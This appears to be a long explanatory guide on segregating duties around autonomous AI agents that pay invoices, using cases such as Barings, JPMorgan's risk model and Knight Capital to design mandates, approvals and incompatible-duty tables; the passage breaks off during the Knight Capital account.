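# Segregation of duties for organizations deploying autonomous AI agents

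## What segregation of duties is and what it assumes

Segregation of duties is the practice of dividing a sensitive task so that no single person can start, approve, carry out and check it. Auditors and security engineers also call it separation of duties. Businesses and governments apply it to payments, payroll, purchasing, securities trading and software changes. Most of their rules date from a time when a human did, or at least triggered, every step. Many organizations now give some of the steps to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools such as payment systems, databases or code. To divide duties around an agent, people need to know what the old division was for and what it assumed.

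### The four duties in one payment

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $40,000 for steel. The payment involves four duties. Authorization is deciding that the company will pay. Custody, as accountants call it, is moving the money or holding the bank login that moves it; for work that involves no asset, it means carrying out the action. Recording is entering the payment in the ledger. Checking is later comparing the ledger with the bank's statement to see that $40,000 left the account once and went to the steel supplier. Checking is usually done by reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same events that different parties produced independently.

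If one clerk both sends payments and keeps the ledger, she can send $40,000 to her own account and record it as a steel purchase. Duties are incompatible when they let one holder both cause a loss and hide it. A colleague who does the reconciliation can catch the theft by reading the payee's name on the bank statement, but if the clerk also does the reconciliation, she can keep the theft hidden.

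The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for small local governments, illustrates the four duties with four named employees. Robert takes cash from customers and carries it to the bank. Michael checks that each day's deposit arrived in full and on time, Angela adjusts the accounting records, and Beth signs checks and authorizes transfers. Robert cannot alter the ledger, and the other three never touch customers' payments. Even in this example the duties are not fully separated, because Angela also reconciles the bank account whose entries she can adjust. Presumably that is tolerable because she has no access to the incoming cash.

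Many of the governments the auditor's office had in mind have fewer than 20 employees, some fewer than 10, and cannot assign four people to one process. They need a compensating control, which is a different safeguard for cases where they cannot separate the duties. The office suggests, for instance, asking an elected official to review the books or trading reviews with a neighboring town.

In its smallest form, segregation takes two people: a maker who prepares an action and a checker who approves it before it takes effect. Bankers also call this the four-eyes principle. In a typical payment system, the maker enters the supplier, account number and amount, and the software holds the payment until a second user approves it under a different login. After the payment is made, the firm still needs someone else to keep the ledger and compare it with the bank statement, because a checker who approved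 a bad payment is not the best person to find it a month later.

Banks divide these duties among separate departments. The front office trades. The middle office measures the traders' risks and calculates their gains and losses. The back office confirms each trade with the other party, settles it and records it, so a trader who wants to hide a loss with a false trade has to get it past people who hear from the other party directly. At Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995, one man ran both trading and settlement in the Singapore office.

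### Errors, accomplices and a little arithmetic

Segregation of duties protects against honest error and fraud. A second person may notice an extra zero. If nobody controls enough of the process to steal and also hide the theft, a thief has to risk asking an accomplice for help. In its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, revised in 2025, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asks managers of federal agencies to separate authority, custody and accounting. GAO concedes that this cannot absolutely stop managers from overriding controls, since two or more employees may act together.

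A second person reduces error by catching some of the faulty payments that the first misses. Suppose the first checker misses a fraction *p* of faulty payments and the second misses a fraction *q*. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by the first doesn't change the second's chance of missing the same payment, then both miss a fraction *pq*. If *p* and *q* are each 5%, both checkers miss 0.25%, or two or three of every 1,000 faulty payments, compared with 50 for the first checker alone.

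All of this depends on independence. The payments that both checkers miss are a subset of those that each one misses, so the joint rate can never exceed the smaller of *p* and *q*. It can rise all the way to that figure, however. Two checkers who overlook exactly the same 50 payments let through 50, and the organization has spent a second salary on nothing. Between these cases the joint rate is

*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)),

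where *ρ* is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. At 5% each and a correlation of 0.5, about 26 of the 1,000 faulty payments get through, roughly ten times the independent figure.

Two checkers have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. People make correlated errors too. For example, two clerks trained by the same supervisor may both trust the same kind of forged invoice. How much a second checker adds therefore depends on how many of the first checker's misses it catches, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

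### From banking rules to computer security

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the major financial centers, set out segregation of duties as a general expectation in its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998). The Committee's earlier guidance covered controls in particular areas, such as interest-rate risk or derivatives trading. The 1998 framework, which the Committee still lists as current, is meant for judging controls over all of a bank's activities, on and off the balance sheet. Principle 6 requires banks to segregate duties appropriately and not to give staff conflicting responsibilities. Banks must also identify potential conflicts of interest, minimize them and have someone independent monitor them.

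A run of large bank losses in the 1990s prompted this. The Committee studied them and concluded that effective internal controls would probably have prevented them. Management at some banks had not supervised closely or built a culture in which people took controls seriously. Other banks had failed to recognize the risks of a new activity, or had let basic controls such as segregation, approvals and reconciliations lapse. Managers at different levels had not shared information, and auditors had missed the problems or had not made sure anyone fixed them. Segregation was one of several controls that failed, so a bank that repaired only segregation would have had little protection from the other failures.

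Segregation of duties came to computer security from accounting. In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial policies for data security. Military policy mainly protected secrets, but they argued that businesses worry more about fraud or mistakes corrupting their records. They proposed that users should change important data only through approved programs that keep the books consistent, and that different people should perform the different parts of an operation. Their most basic rule was that anyone allowed to create or certify such a program must not be allowed to run it. The paper prompted a workshop that October, which was sponsored in part by the National Bureau of Standards, now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and is recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on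 Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls* (SP 800-53), the US government's catalogue of security controls, now lists separation of duties as its own control, AC-5. AC-5 requires an organization to identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and to define access permissions that support the separation. In its commentary, NIST adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions, and that organizations should consider all their systems together because one person's conflicting duties may be in two different systems.

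The word "individuals" in AC-5 makes it unclear whether the control covers software agents. The next control in the catalogue, AC-6, is least privilege, which means giving each user only the access that the task needs. NIST applies AC-6 to users and to processes acting on their behalf, which includes agents. AC-5 has no such phrase, although its commentary mentions "roles" as well as individuals, so an organization has to decide for itself that an agent counts. The GAO standards leave a similar gap. Their paragraphs on segregation cover employees and individuals, while a footnote on AI calls for managers to control risks in data sources and data processing but doesn't specify who, or what, holds which duty.

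### How an agent comes to hold a duty

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, often called a harness, supplies a goal, some instructions and a list of tools with descriptions. The model responds with a request, for example to pay $40,000 to a certain account. The harness passes the request to the payment system and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. The loop ends when the model treats the task as finished or the harness stops it.

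*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) contrasts agents with conventional applications, which run a fairly stable set of operations through predefined workflows. An agent selects among actions, revises its plan as results come in, and may delegate parts of the work to other agents, so nobody can predict its exact sequence of actions from the program.

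For each request, the payment system checks a credential, which is a password, key or token that identifies an account and determines what the account may do. An administrator either sets up an account for the agent or lets it use an employee's login. If the agent uses an employee's login, the log shows the employee's name against whatever the agent did. A separate account creates a less obvious problem, because an employee can tell the agent what to pay and then approve the payment herself. The payment passes the software's check for two users, although one person has made both decisions.

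NIST describes a related danger under AC-6. Software that runs with higher privileges than its users may indirectly give them more power than they were assigned. For example, a clerk who isn't authorized to release payments can ask an agent that is authorized to release one.

No settled guidance on such credentials exists yet. In a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks industry and government how organizations should identify, authenticate and control agents.

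### Which assumptions fail

Permissions are only one of the things that restrain employees. Shajari points out that organizations give trusted insiders a great deal of authority, and can do so because professional judgment, supervision, incentives and the prospect of punishment also restrain them. An employee with the ability and formal permission to do something may still hold back because it looks wrong in the circumstances or could end their career. Shajari argues that agents do not inherently respond to careers or reputations, or face penalties as people do. An organization also cannot assume that an agent will recognize an exceptional case and stop on its own.

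This weakens the protection against fraud in particular. A clerk in search of an accomplice has to approach a colleague who may report her. Approaching an agent carries no such risk unless somebody has built it to refuse and to raise an alarm. Several of the usual ways of catching a dishonest employee stop working as well. The Office of the Washington State Auditor advises managers to notice who works late or at weekends and whose style of life has changed, to enforce annual leave, and to rotate assignments so that employees see one another's work. An agent works every weekend and takes no leave, and a manager who rotates two copies of the same program will learn nothing from it. (In fairness, an agent has no gambling debts either, so some familiar motives for theft go away.)

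Segregation of duties also assumes that work happens at human speed. A clerk who enters 60 payments a day can do limited damage between daily reconciliations. An agent that makes one payment a second makes 60 in a minute and 28,800 in an eight-hour day. Daily reconciliation detects errors as well as before, but it prevents much less of the loss because many more payments have already gone out. A human checker who reads payments one at a time can't keep up either, and must delay payments or let some through unread.

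Job descriptions also fail to define an agent's duties, though this is less obvious. Segregation rules attach duties to a post, and the person in the post is expected to know its limits. An agent's duties are in practice whatever its tools and credentials permit, whether or not anyone meant to assign them. A new clerk who takes over a post has to be issued a new login, but an agent can change while its account stays the same. Shajari lists updates to the model, instructions, tools and stored memory, any of which may alter what the agent does without changing its identity or credentials.

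The last assumption is that a different mind performs each step. If Robert, Michael, Angela and Beth were four agents running on one model, the organization chart would still show four separate duties. But an invoice that misleads the first agent may well mislead the other three for the same reasons, so the *ρ* in the formula above could be far from zero. Using models from different companies may not fix this, since researchers have measured correlated errors between those too. A large company that staffs its accounts department this way, with one human supervisor, is in much the same position as the town with a single clerk. Like the town, it needs compensating controls, and it handles far more money.

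### Which assumptions survive

People still write an agent's instructions, choose its tools, issue its credentials and approve at least some of its actions, and someone can still profit from a misdirected payment. The older rules for computer systems fit these people fairly well. GAO advises agencies to consider separating the people who design, test and implement a system, and separating those who process transactions from those who manage the databases, so that no individual controls every critical stage. Clark and Wilson's rule against running a program that one has certified also applies almost unchanged.

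Some of the old controls can also be built into software. In Shajari's examples, separation of duties can become independent approval, written procedures can become machine-enforced policies, and supervision can become a requirement for human authorization. Reconciliation hardly needs to change, because the bank produces its own statement whether a clerk or an agent sent the money, and a person with no stake in the payment can still compare that statement with the ledger.

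Deploying an agent changes the list of people whose duties need separating. In the steel example, the list contained the manager, the clerk who sent the money, the bookkeeper and whoever read the bank statement. If an agent takes the clerk's place, an engineer who can edit its instructions may be able to redirect the $40,000 without logging in to the payment system, so a list that covers only people with payment logins will omit her.

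## Deciding which duties to keep apart

### The duties that Barings joined

Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary of the British bank. His authorized business was arbitrage in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. He bought futures on either the Singapore or Osaka exchange, sold matching ones on the other, and kept the small difference in price. Barings' managers saw little risk in this because every purchase had a matching sale. For about two and a half years, he also made unauthorized bets on Japanese shares and bonds, with no offsetting trades, and lost money.

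The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that Barings' hidden losses had passed £200 million by the end of 1994, a year for which its draft accounts showed a profit of £102 million. The losses reached £827 million by 27 February 1995, and closing out the remaining positions raised the total to £927 million. The group had about £350 million of capital, so it might have survived if somebody had found the losses at the end of 1994.

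Leeson hid the losses in an account numbered 88888. *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months* (Gleeson, 1995) describes his method, drawing on a confidential report to Barings' administrators. Staff in Singapore thought the account belonged to London, but London never received reports on it. Leeson had the staff shred the office copy of its statements and give him the customer's copy. At the end of each month he apparently had them enter fictitious debts owed to the firm to bring the balance close to zero, then reverse the entries a day or more later. He could order all this because he ran the back office as well as the trading.

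Leeson could hide losses with false entries, but he still needed cash to fund them. A futures exchange requires a cash deposit, called margin, and asks for more as a position loses value. At the end of each trading day, Leeson or his staff asked London for the money in round sums. The settlements office in London worked out how much its clients' positions required and assumed that any excess covered trades by a sister company, Baring Securities Japan, which in fact got its funding elsewhere. The unreconciled amount grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995.

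In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned of an "excessive concentration of powers" in Leeson's hands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments*. Kenneth Clarke, then Britain's finance minister, told Parliament that the auditors had recommended taking the back office away from Leeson and that Barings had failed to do it (Hansard, 1995). *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995) reports that the head of the Singapore office did not accept until February 1995 that the settlements job should be split. By then Barings' managers had finally ordered a reconciliation of the client loans and assigned it to a regional operations director and Leeson himself.

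Leeson made trades and controlled how his staff booked them. His office requested cash and supplied the evidence that it needed the cash. When managers finally wanted the accounts checked, they turned to Leeson, who kept those accounts.

The auditors' remedy, a separate head of settlements, might well have exposed the losses, since that person would have received the 88888 statements and had no reason to shred them. But Singapore's official inspectors found that Leeson dominated the staff, who did what he told them, according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*. A settlements manager in the same small office might have deferred to the star trader too. A High Court judge later heard the Singapore company's claim against one of its auditors. According to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, the judge found that small brokers in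 Singapore usually put one person in charge of both trading and settlements, and that this added only minimally to the risk. The judge faulted the company for failing to supervise how Leeson ran settlements, and managers in London for failing to investigate the dollars they were sending him.

The most useful single separation would probably have been in London, between the people who sent the money and someone who matched it with trading positions. Leeson could falsify a ledger in Singapore, but to cover a large loss he eventually had to ask people outside his control for real money. At the end of 1993, £22 million was unreconciled, close to the hidden loss at the time, which Clarke put at more than £20 million. A proper match would therefore have pointed to roughly the right sum 14 months before the collapse. The data for such a match existed. According to *Baring Securities had full details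 of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, Baring Securities, the group's securities company, received details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades every day.

Whoever did the matching would have had to work from the exchange's figures rather than trust Singapore's paperwork, because Leeson was willing to forge documents and showed the external auditors a false confirmation of a debt. That person would also have needed a manager prepared to act, but nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities in 1994.

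### Listing the actions and the duties

A firm that deploys an agent can look for combinations of duties like Leeson's before the agent starts work. Suppose the manufacturer that owed $40,000 for steel hands its supplier payments to an agent. The agent pays 400 invoices a day and gets 4 wrong, so over 250 working days it makes 100,000 payments, 1,000 of them wrong. Most of these are duplicates or incorrect amounts paid to genuine suppliers, who will usually return the money. Occasionally a payment goes to an account that a fraudster controls, and the firm is unlikely to recover it.

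The firm first lists everything the agent can do, including actions that its tools allow but nobody intends. For each action, it asks how much harm one mistake or abuse could cause and whether anyone could undo it.

| Action | What one mistake can cost | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice with its purchase order and delivery record | Nothing until the agent pays | Yes, by repeating the match |
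| Pay a known supplier | The amount of the payment | Usually, through a refund or a credit |
| Create a supplier | Every later payment to that supplier | Easily before the first payment, rarely after it |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment until someone notices | Easily before the next payment, rarely after it |
| Enter a payment in the ledger | Nothing directly, but a false entry can hide a loss | Yes, if another record survives |

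The size of an action includes what it makes possible later. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, but it redirects every later payment to that supplier, so it deserves a stricter grade than paying one invoice. Repetition also matters, because an agent that makes 400 payments a day can send out $2 million daily even if each payment is capped at $5,000.

*Control 2.8*, a 2026 template for financial firms that run agents on Microsoft's Power Platform, grades agents by how widely they are shared. It requires no segregation for a personal agent. For a team's agent, the creator and approver must be different people. For an enterprise agent, such as one that deals with customers, the creator, reviewer, approver and deployer must be four different people. Requiring more separation as risk rises makes sense, but the number of users is a poor guide to risk when money is involved. A bookkeeper's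 personal agent with access to the company's bank account can do far more harm than a shared agent that answers questions about annual leave.

The next nine duties concern the agent. Its owner, the named person who answers for its purpose and results, usually writes the mandate, a document that states what the agent may do, within which limits and for whom. Someone builds the agent, which includes writing its instructions and choosing its tools, and someone approves its deployment. Once the agent is running, an approver decides on the actions that the mandate reserves for a person. An administrator holds the credentials and so can issue, use or reset the agent's logins. Someone controls the records, both the ledger and the log of what the agent did. A monitor watches the agent, follows up alerts and reconciles its payments. Someone can stop the agent, and someone can change its limits.

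Even if the agent makes most of the ledger entries, the duty of recording belongs to whoever decides how entries get into the ledger and who may change them.

### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, nobody may hold both duties. An engineer who builds the agent never gets the right to approve its payments, even those unrelated to her. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both duties but may not use both on the same transaction. For example, two clerks may each request payments and approve the other's, but the software blocks either from approving her own.

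Dynamic separation needs fewer people. If a firm has three clerks and uses static separation, it might let one request payments and two approve them, and work stops when the requester is ill. If all three may do both, the work can go on with any one of them away. The price is that the software has to keep track of who did what on every payment, and that two friends can slip into approving each other's requests unread. (Security engineers also use "dynamic" for a weaker rule, under which a user can't have both roles active in one login session. A user can defeat that rule by logging out and in again, so it is worth finding out which one a product enforces.)

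Agents make the dynamic rule harder to apply. The software has to compare the approver with the person behind the request, but the request comes from the agent's account, so the system must also record who asked the agent to make it. Changes to the agent's instructions are a bigger problem because they are not transactions. An engineer who edits the instructions on Monday influences all 400 payments on Tuesday, but her name does not appear in the history of any of them. Duties that shape every later payment therefore need static separation, while dynamic separation is enough for duties that people perform one payment at a time.

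### The incompatible pairs

The basic test is whether one person who held both duties could cause a loss and hide it. With an agent, it makes sense to also separate pairs that would let one person alone cause a large loss, even openly, because the agent may finish paying before anyone looks. The table shows the results of both tests for the nine duties. S marks a pair for static separation, D a pair for dynamic separation, and a dot means one person may hold both.

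| | Building | Approving deployment | Approving actions | Holding credentials | Recording | Monitoring | Stopping | Changing limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing the mandate** | · | S | · | · | S | S | · | S |
| **Building** | | S | S | S | S | S | · | S |
| **Approving deployment** | | | · | · | S | S | · | · |
| **Approving actions** | | | | S | S | D | · | S |
| **Holding credentials** | | | | | S | S | · | S |
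| **Recording** | | | | | | D | · | S |
| **Monitoring** | | | | | | | · | S |
| **Stopping** | | | | | | | | · |

In the invoice example, an engineer who both builds the agent and approves its actions can instruct it to pay a company she owns, then approve the payment herself. The agent's ordinary errors help hide the fraud, because the firm is used to about 4 wrong payments a day. If she adds one false invoice each day, a monitor who only counts errors finds 5 and has no particular reason to worry, and after a year she has collected 250 payments.

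An approver who holds the agent's credentials can log in as the agent, enter a payment and approve it under his own name, all without changing the agent's instructions. Dynamic separation can't catch this because the payment's history shows the agent as the maker, so the table marks this pair of duties S.

Changing limits conflicts with nearly every other duty. Suppose the mandate requires a person to approve payments above $5,000. An approver who can raise that limit to $50,000 can let the steel supplier's $40,000 invoice, and any false invoice of the same size, be paid without approval. A monitor who can change limits can switch off the alerts she is supposed to follow up.

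For recording and monitoring the table asks only for dynamic separation, so a bookkeeper may reconcile accounts in which she makes no entries.

Honest errors matter for the monitor's work too. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice for $1,900 as $9,100, pays $9,100 and enters that amount in the ledger. The ledger now agrees with the bank statement, so a monitor who compares only those two will find nothing wrong. She has to compare the payment with a record the agent did not write, such as the purchase order or the supplier's statement of account, just as Barings needed the exchange's figures.

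Stopping the agent conflicts with no other duty. Anyone who sees payments going wrong should be able to stop the agent, and in this example an unnecessary stop only makes some payments late. Someone may change the agent while it is stopped, however, so whoever restarts it is in effect approving a deployment. Restarting therefore conflicts with the same duties as approving a deployment.

The table also implies a minimum of six people, because building, approving actions, holding credentials, recording, monitoring and changing limits all conflict with one another. The other three duties don't require anyone else. The builder can write the mandate, the person who changes limits can approve deployment, and the monitor can stop the agent. The same six people can look after many agents, but many firms don't have six people to spare.

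### Counting the people who control the agents

A firm that fills some of those places with more agents needs to count the people who control the agents. Suppose one agent creates suppliers and another pays them, each under its own login. If one engineer configures both agents, she can have one create a supplier and the other pay it, so the duties are separate only on the organization chart. Adding a third agent to approve the payments won't help if she writes its instructions as well.

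Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a way to do the counting. They group the parts of a system into trust domains. A domain contains everything under shared control, for example because the same party runs it, owns its keys or can update it. A set of domains *X* is sufficient for an action if it can make the action happen without a decision from any domain outside *X*. It is minimal if no smaller set within *X* is sufficient. When a minimal set has one member, one party can make the payment alone, however many components the payment passes through.

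In the invoice example, a large payment ordinarily needs the agent to propose it and the approver to agree. The minimal set appears to be the engineer, who controls the agent, and the approver. Wu and colleagues would also have the firm include less common routes, such as updates, overrides and password recovery. Suppose the payment system's administrator can reset the approver's password and log in as her. The engineer and the administrator can then make the payment without the approver. If one person does both the engineer's and the administrator's jobs, as often happens in a small company, that person can make the payment alone.

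Wu and colleagues, who work for the security company Havenlon, found a similar drop in a model of Havenlon's own protocol. The ordinary route to the protected action required five domains, but a route that replaced a digital certificate required only three. They suggest a shorter test for firms without time for a full analysis. A second component adds no separation if the party it is supposed to restrain can change the component's rule, manufacture all the inputs it accepts, disable it or bypass it.

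They also distinguish the power to cause an event from the power to produce or suppress the official account of it. A firm can apply this distinction by counting who can make a payment happen and, separately, who can decide what the records show. If one person can do both alone, he is in Leeson's position. The count will miss any route the firm forgets to list, such as an old recovery login. *Control 2.8* describes another route that is easy to miss, where restrictions that a firm assigns to groups of users may not apply to the accounts that automated software uses to log in. The template's compensating control is to audit those accounts' permissions separately and review them every quarter.

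### When there are too few people

According to The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal*, Barings' auditors accepted that Leeson "must continue to take an active role" in both the front and back offices because the back office lacked experienced and senior staff. They also worried that profits would suffer if he left for a competitor. Many small firms will recognize this argument. The shortage may well have been real, but it was a reason to have someone outside Singapore check his work.

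If a firm has only two people to handle the invoice agent, it should first separate running the agent from checking it. A clerk might build the agent and hold its credentials, while a manager compares the payments on the bank statements with purchase orders and delivery records. She should get the statements directly from the bank so that the clerk can't alter them.

The next priority is for the manager to approve every new supplier and every change of bank details, after calling the supplier on a number the firm already had. These requests are much rarer than payments, and the losses that are hardest to reverse begin with them. She should also set the payment limits at the bank, where neither the clerk nor the agent can raise them.

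A third person, such as an outside accountant or a part-time bookkeeper with no access to the agent, should take over the records from the clerk. Until then, the clerk can both have the agent make payments and adjust the ledger, so the manager should not rely much on the ledger when she looks for missing money.

The manager now holds approval, limits and monitoring, which the table would give to different people. If she owns the whole business, she would mostly be stealing from herself. If she has partners, lenders or donors, someone from outside should review her approvals, because managers also steal. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest biennial member survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers frauds that people commit against their own employers. It reports a median loss of $475,000 when an owner or executive was responsible and $50,000 when an ordinary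 employee was.

When two duties have to stay with one person, the firm can often reduce the risk by limiting what the agent can do. An agent with no tool for creating suppliers can't pay one that its builder has just invented, unless the builder can create the supplier some other way. Holding each day's payments until the next morning gives the manager time to cancel them.

Sampling takes less work but is a weaker control. If the manager examines 20 of the 400 payments at random each day, she will find one wrong payment every five days on average. That may be enough for her to notice that errors are rising, but it prevents few of them.

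ACFE's survey gives small firms some reason to make the effort. Organizations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss of any size group, at $126,000. The medians for larger groups were not much lower, at $100,000 to $123,000, but a firm of 30 people will usually find a loss of that size harder to absorb. An agent that pays invoices is exposed to billing schemes, in which an employee gets the employer to pay false or inflated invoices. These schemes made up 21% of cases and had a median loss of $90,000.

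ACFE attributes more than half of the frauds in its survey to missing controls or to someone overriding existing ones. Adding lack of management review brings the share to 70%, according to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary of the survey by the accounting firm Porte Brown. The summary also reports that median losses were 55% lower at organizations with management review than at those without it, 53% lower with proactive data monitoring, 50% lower with surprise audits and 49% lower with job rotation and compulsory vacations. All of these controls suit a small firm better than hiring four more people. Rotation and vacations are still useful checks on the clerk who configures the agent, because someone else has to look after it while he is away.

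These percentages probably overstate how much the controls reduce losses, though. A formal code of conduct was also associated with a 50% lower median loss, and a document alone is unlikely to halve losses. Organizations that write such codes probably also do other things well, and the same may be true of those that hold surprise audits. The survey compares organizations that differ in many ways, so it can't separate these effects.

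ACFE's method of collecting cases adds other limits. According to its web page for the *Report to the Nations* (2026), ACFE asked each examiner about the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024, and only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who did it. ACFE could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. Asking for the largest case pushes the typical loss upwards, and undiscovered frauds are missing. The survey didn't cover organizations without a fraud, so it can't show how much a control lowers the chance of having one. It also leaves out honest mistakes, which account for most of the invoice agent's 1,000 wrong payments a year.

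The median loss was $55,000 for frauds by one person and $324,000 for frauds by three or more. Accomplices may be able to get past controls that would stop a person acting alone, as the theory of segregation predicts. But larger frauds may also require more people, or investigators may search more thoroughly for everyone involved when the loss is large. In either case, the single-person figure may understate what one person could take while controlling several agents, because the agents can do work that would otherwise require accomplices.

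Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A firm that replaces its payments clerks with an agent loses some of the people who might have reported fraud. Almost a third of the tips came from suppliers and customers, so even a very small firm should give its suppliers a way to reach someone other than the person who runs the agent.

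## Setting the agent's mandate and controlling changes to it

An approver needs the agent's written mandate to judge whether a payment is proper, and a monitor needs it to tell whether the agent has overstepped. Everyone with a duty around the agent works from that document, so the firm also has to control who can change it and who can change the agent itself.

### What a mandate states

*Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) advises banks to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. A mandate turns these into testable rules. It states the agent's purpose, the actions it may take, its limits per action and per day, the actions it must never take, and when it must stop and ask a person. A short mandate for the invoice agent might read as follows.

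| Clause | Mandate for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay genuine invoices from approved suppliers, in the right amount and by the due date. The owner is the head of accounts payable, by name. |
| May | Match invoices with purchase orders and delivery records. Pay suppliers already on the list, using the bank details on file. Enter those payments in the ledger. |
| Limits without a person's approval | $5,000 per payment, $10,000 per supplier per day, $400,000 in total per day. |
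| Must not | Create suppliers, change bank details, alter past ledger entries or logs, change its own instructions or limits, or hand work to another agent. |
| Hold the invoice and ask | The amount differs from the purchase order by more than 2%, the invoice resembles one already paid, or the sender asks for new bank details or unusual haste. |
| Stop all payments and ask | The agent reaches the daily total, or the payment system returns a result that the agent can't explain. |
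| Expiry | Six months after approval, unless the owner and approver renew it. |

The limit per supplier stops the agent from splitting the $40,000 steel invoice into eight payments of $5,000, which no approver would see. The daily total limits how much the agent can pay out through repeated small payments. If the firm's small invoices normally come to about $250,000 a day, a cap of $400,000 leaves room for a busy day.

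The list of forbidden actions is useful even though the agent may do only what the mandate permits. The builder uses it to decide which tools to leave out, and testers use it to decide what to try to make the agent do.

Before setting the tolerances, the owner should work out how much staff time the agent's questions will take. If the agent holds a tenth of its 400 daily invoices and each one takes a clerk five minutes, the clerk spends more than three hours a day answering questions. A clerk with that workload will probably start answering without looking at the invoices.

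The mandate is written for people, and the agent may never see it. The builder translates it into instructions for the model and settings in other software. Numerical limits, such as a $5,000 maximum, belong in the payment system, where they hold whatever the model does. A limit in the instructions works only if the model reads the amount correctly and complies. A clause about invoices that resemble one already paid requires some judgment, so part of it has to stay in the instructions, and that part needs the most testing.

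### Who writes it, tests it and approves it

The owner writes the mandate, and the deployment approver signs off on it together with the finished agent. Whoever controls the limits then enters them in the payment system, where neither the owner nor the builder can change them.

After the mandate is written and before it is approved, someone other than the builder should test the agent against it. The clerk who will approve the agent's larger payments is a good choice, because she knows what odd invoices look like. She needs a random selection of past invoices for which the firm knows the right answer, and a set of invoices made up to test each clause, such as a duplicate with a new invoice number or a polite letter announcing new bank details. The made-up set is needed because a random selection may contain no attempted fraud.

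The random set has to be larger than most people would guess. Suppose a change to the invoice agent's instructions doubles its error rate from 1% to 2%, and the tester tries the new version on 100 past invoices. She should expect two errors, compared with one from the old version. If she rejects any version with three or more errors, she will catch the doubling only about a third of the time. With 1,000 invoices, she should expect 20 errors compared with 10. If she rejects at 16 or more, she will catch the doubling about 85% of the time and wrongly reject an unchanged agent about 5% of the time. The agent normally takes two and a half days to process 1,000 invoices, but it can do so far faster in a test. The slow part is assembling 1,000 invoices with reliable answers, which the firm has to do only once if it keeps the set up to date.

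It also helps to run the old and new versions on the same invoices and read only the cases where they differ. JPMorgan Chase skipped this kind of comparison when it replaced one of its risk models in 2012.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The traders worked in London for the Chief Investment Office (CIO), the unit that invested the bank's spare deposits. A management task force reported on the losses in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee did so in March.

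The bank limited the office's value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. Early in 2012 the office adopted a new VaR model that its own staff had helped to produce, and its reported risk fell by roughly half. A desk whose measured risk halves can double its positions without reporting any more risk than before. The office still breached its risk limits repeatedly in the following months, and it did not cut its positions in response.

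The traders also estimated the value of their positions each day. A valuation group was supposed to check the estimates independently, but it relied on the traders' own prices, so its agreement was weak evidence that the estimates were accurate.

JPMorgan had formally separated duties for the VaR model by requiring approval from a Model Review Group outside the trading desk. According to the task force's findings, reproduced by the project-management firm Calleam, the group asked for only limited back-testing (comparing a model's past estimates with the losses that followed) and did not analyze the results well. It concentrated on the method and on test results that the CIO had submitted. It did not compare the new model's figures with the old model's because it assumed the new one, being more sophisticated, would be more accurate. It approved the model even though it had noted that staff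 were calculating VaR by hand in spreadsheets.

JPMorgan Chase had already conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that the Chief Investment Office's judgment, execution and escalation were poor and that scrutiny of the office had not kept pace. A bank investigating itself has reasons to blame one office, but the task force also faulted the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, for not testing what his subordinates told him. Two regulators issued consent orders in January 2013, and JPMorgan Chase reported that many of the changes they required matched the task force's recommendations.

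Whoever is subject to a limit in a mandate should not control how the firm measures compliance with it. A lower risk figure was not wrong in itself. The desk may well have understood the old model's faults better than anyone, and could reasonably have proposed a new one. But someone else needed to run both models on the same positions and explain the difference before the new figure replaced the old one as the binding measure.

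The payment system or the bank should total the invoice agent's daily spending. If the firm totals it from ledger entries that the agent makes, an invoice paid at $9,100 but entered at $1,900 counts as only $1,900 against the daily limit. The firm should also be careful about how the agent's owner measures its error rate. Suppliers refund most of the wrong payments, so an owner who doesn't count refunded payments as errors can cut the reported rate by more than half without improving the agent.

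### Knight Capital and the eighth server

JPMorgan's reviewers did a poor check, but at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, nobody checked the software release at all. On August 1, 2012, the faulty release cost Knight more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the details, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

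Knight was adding code to its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function named Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

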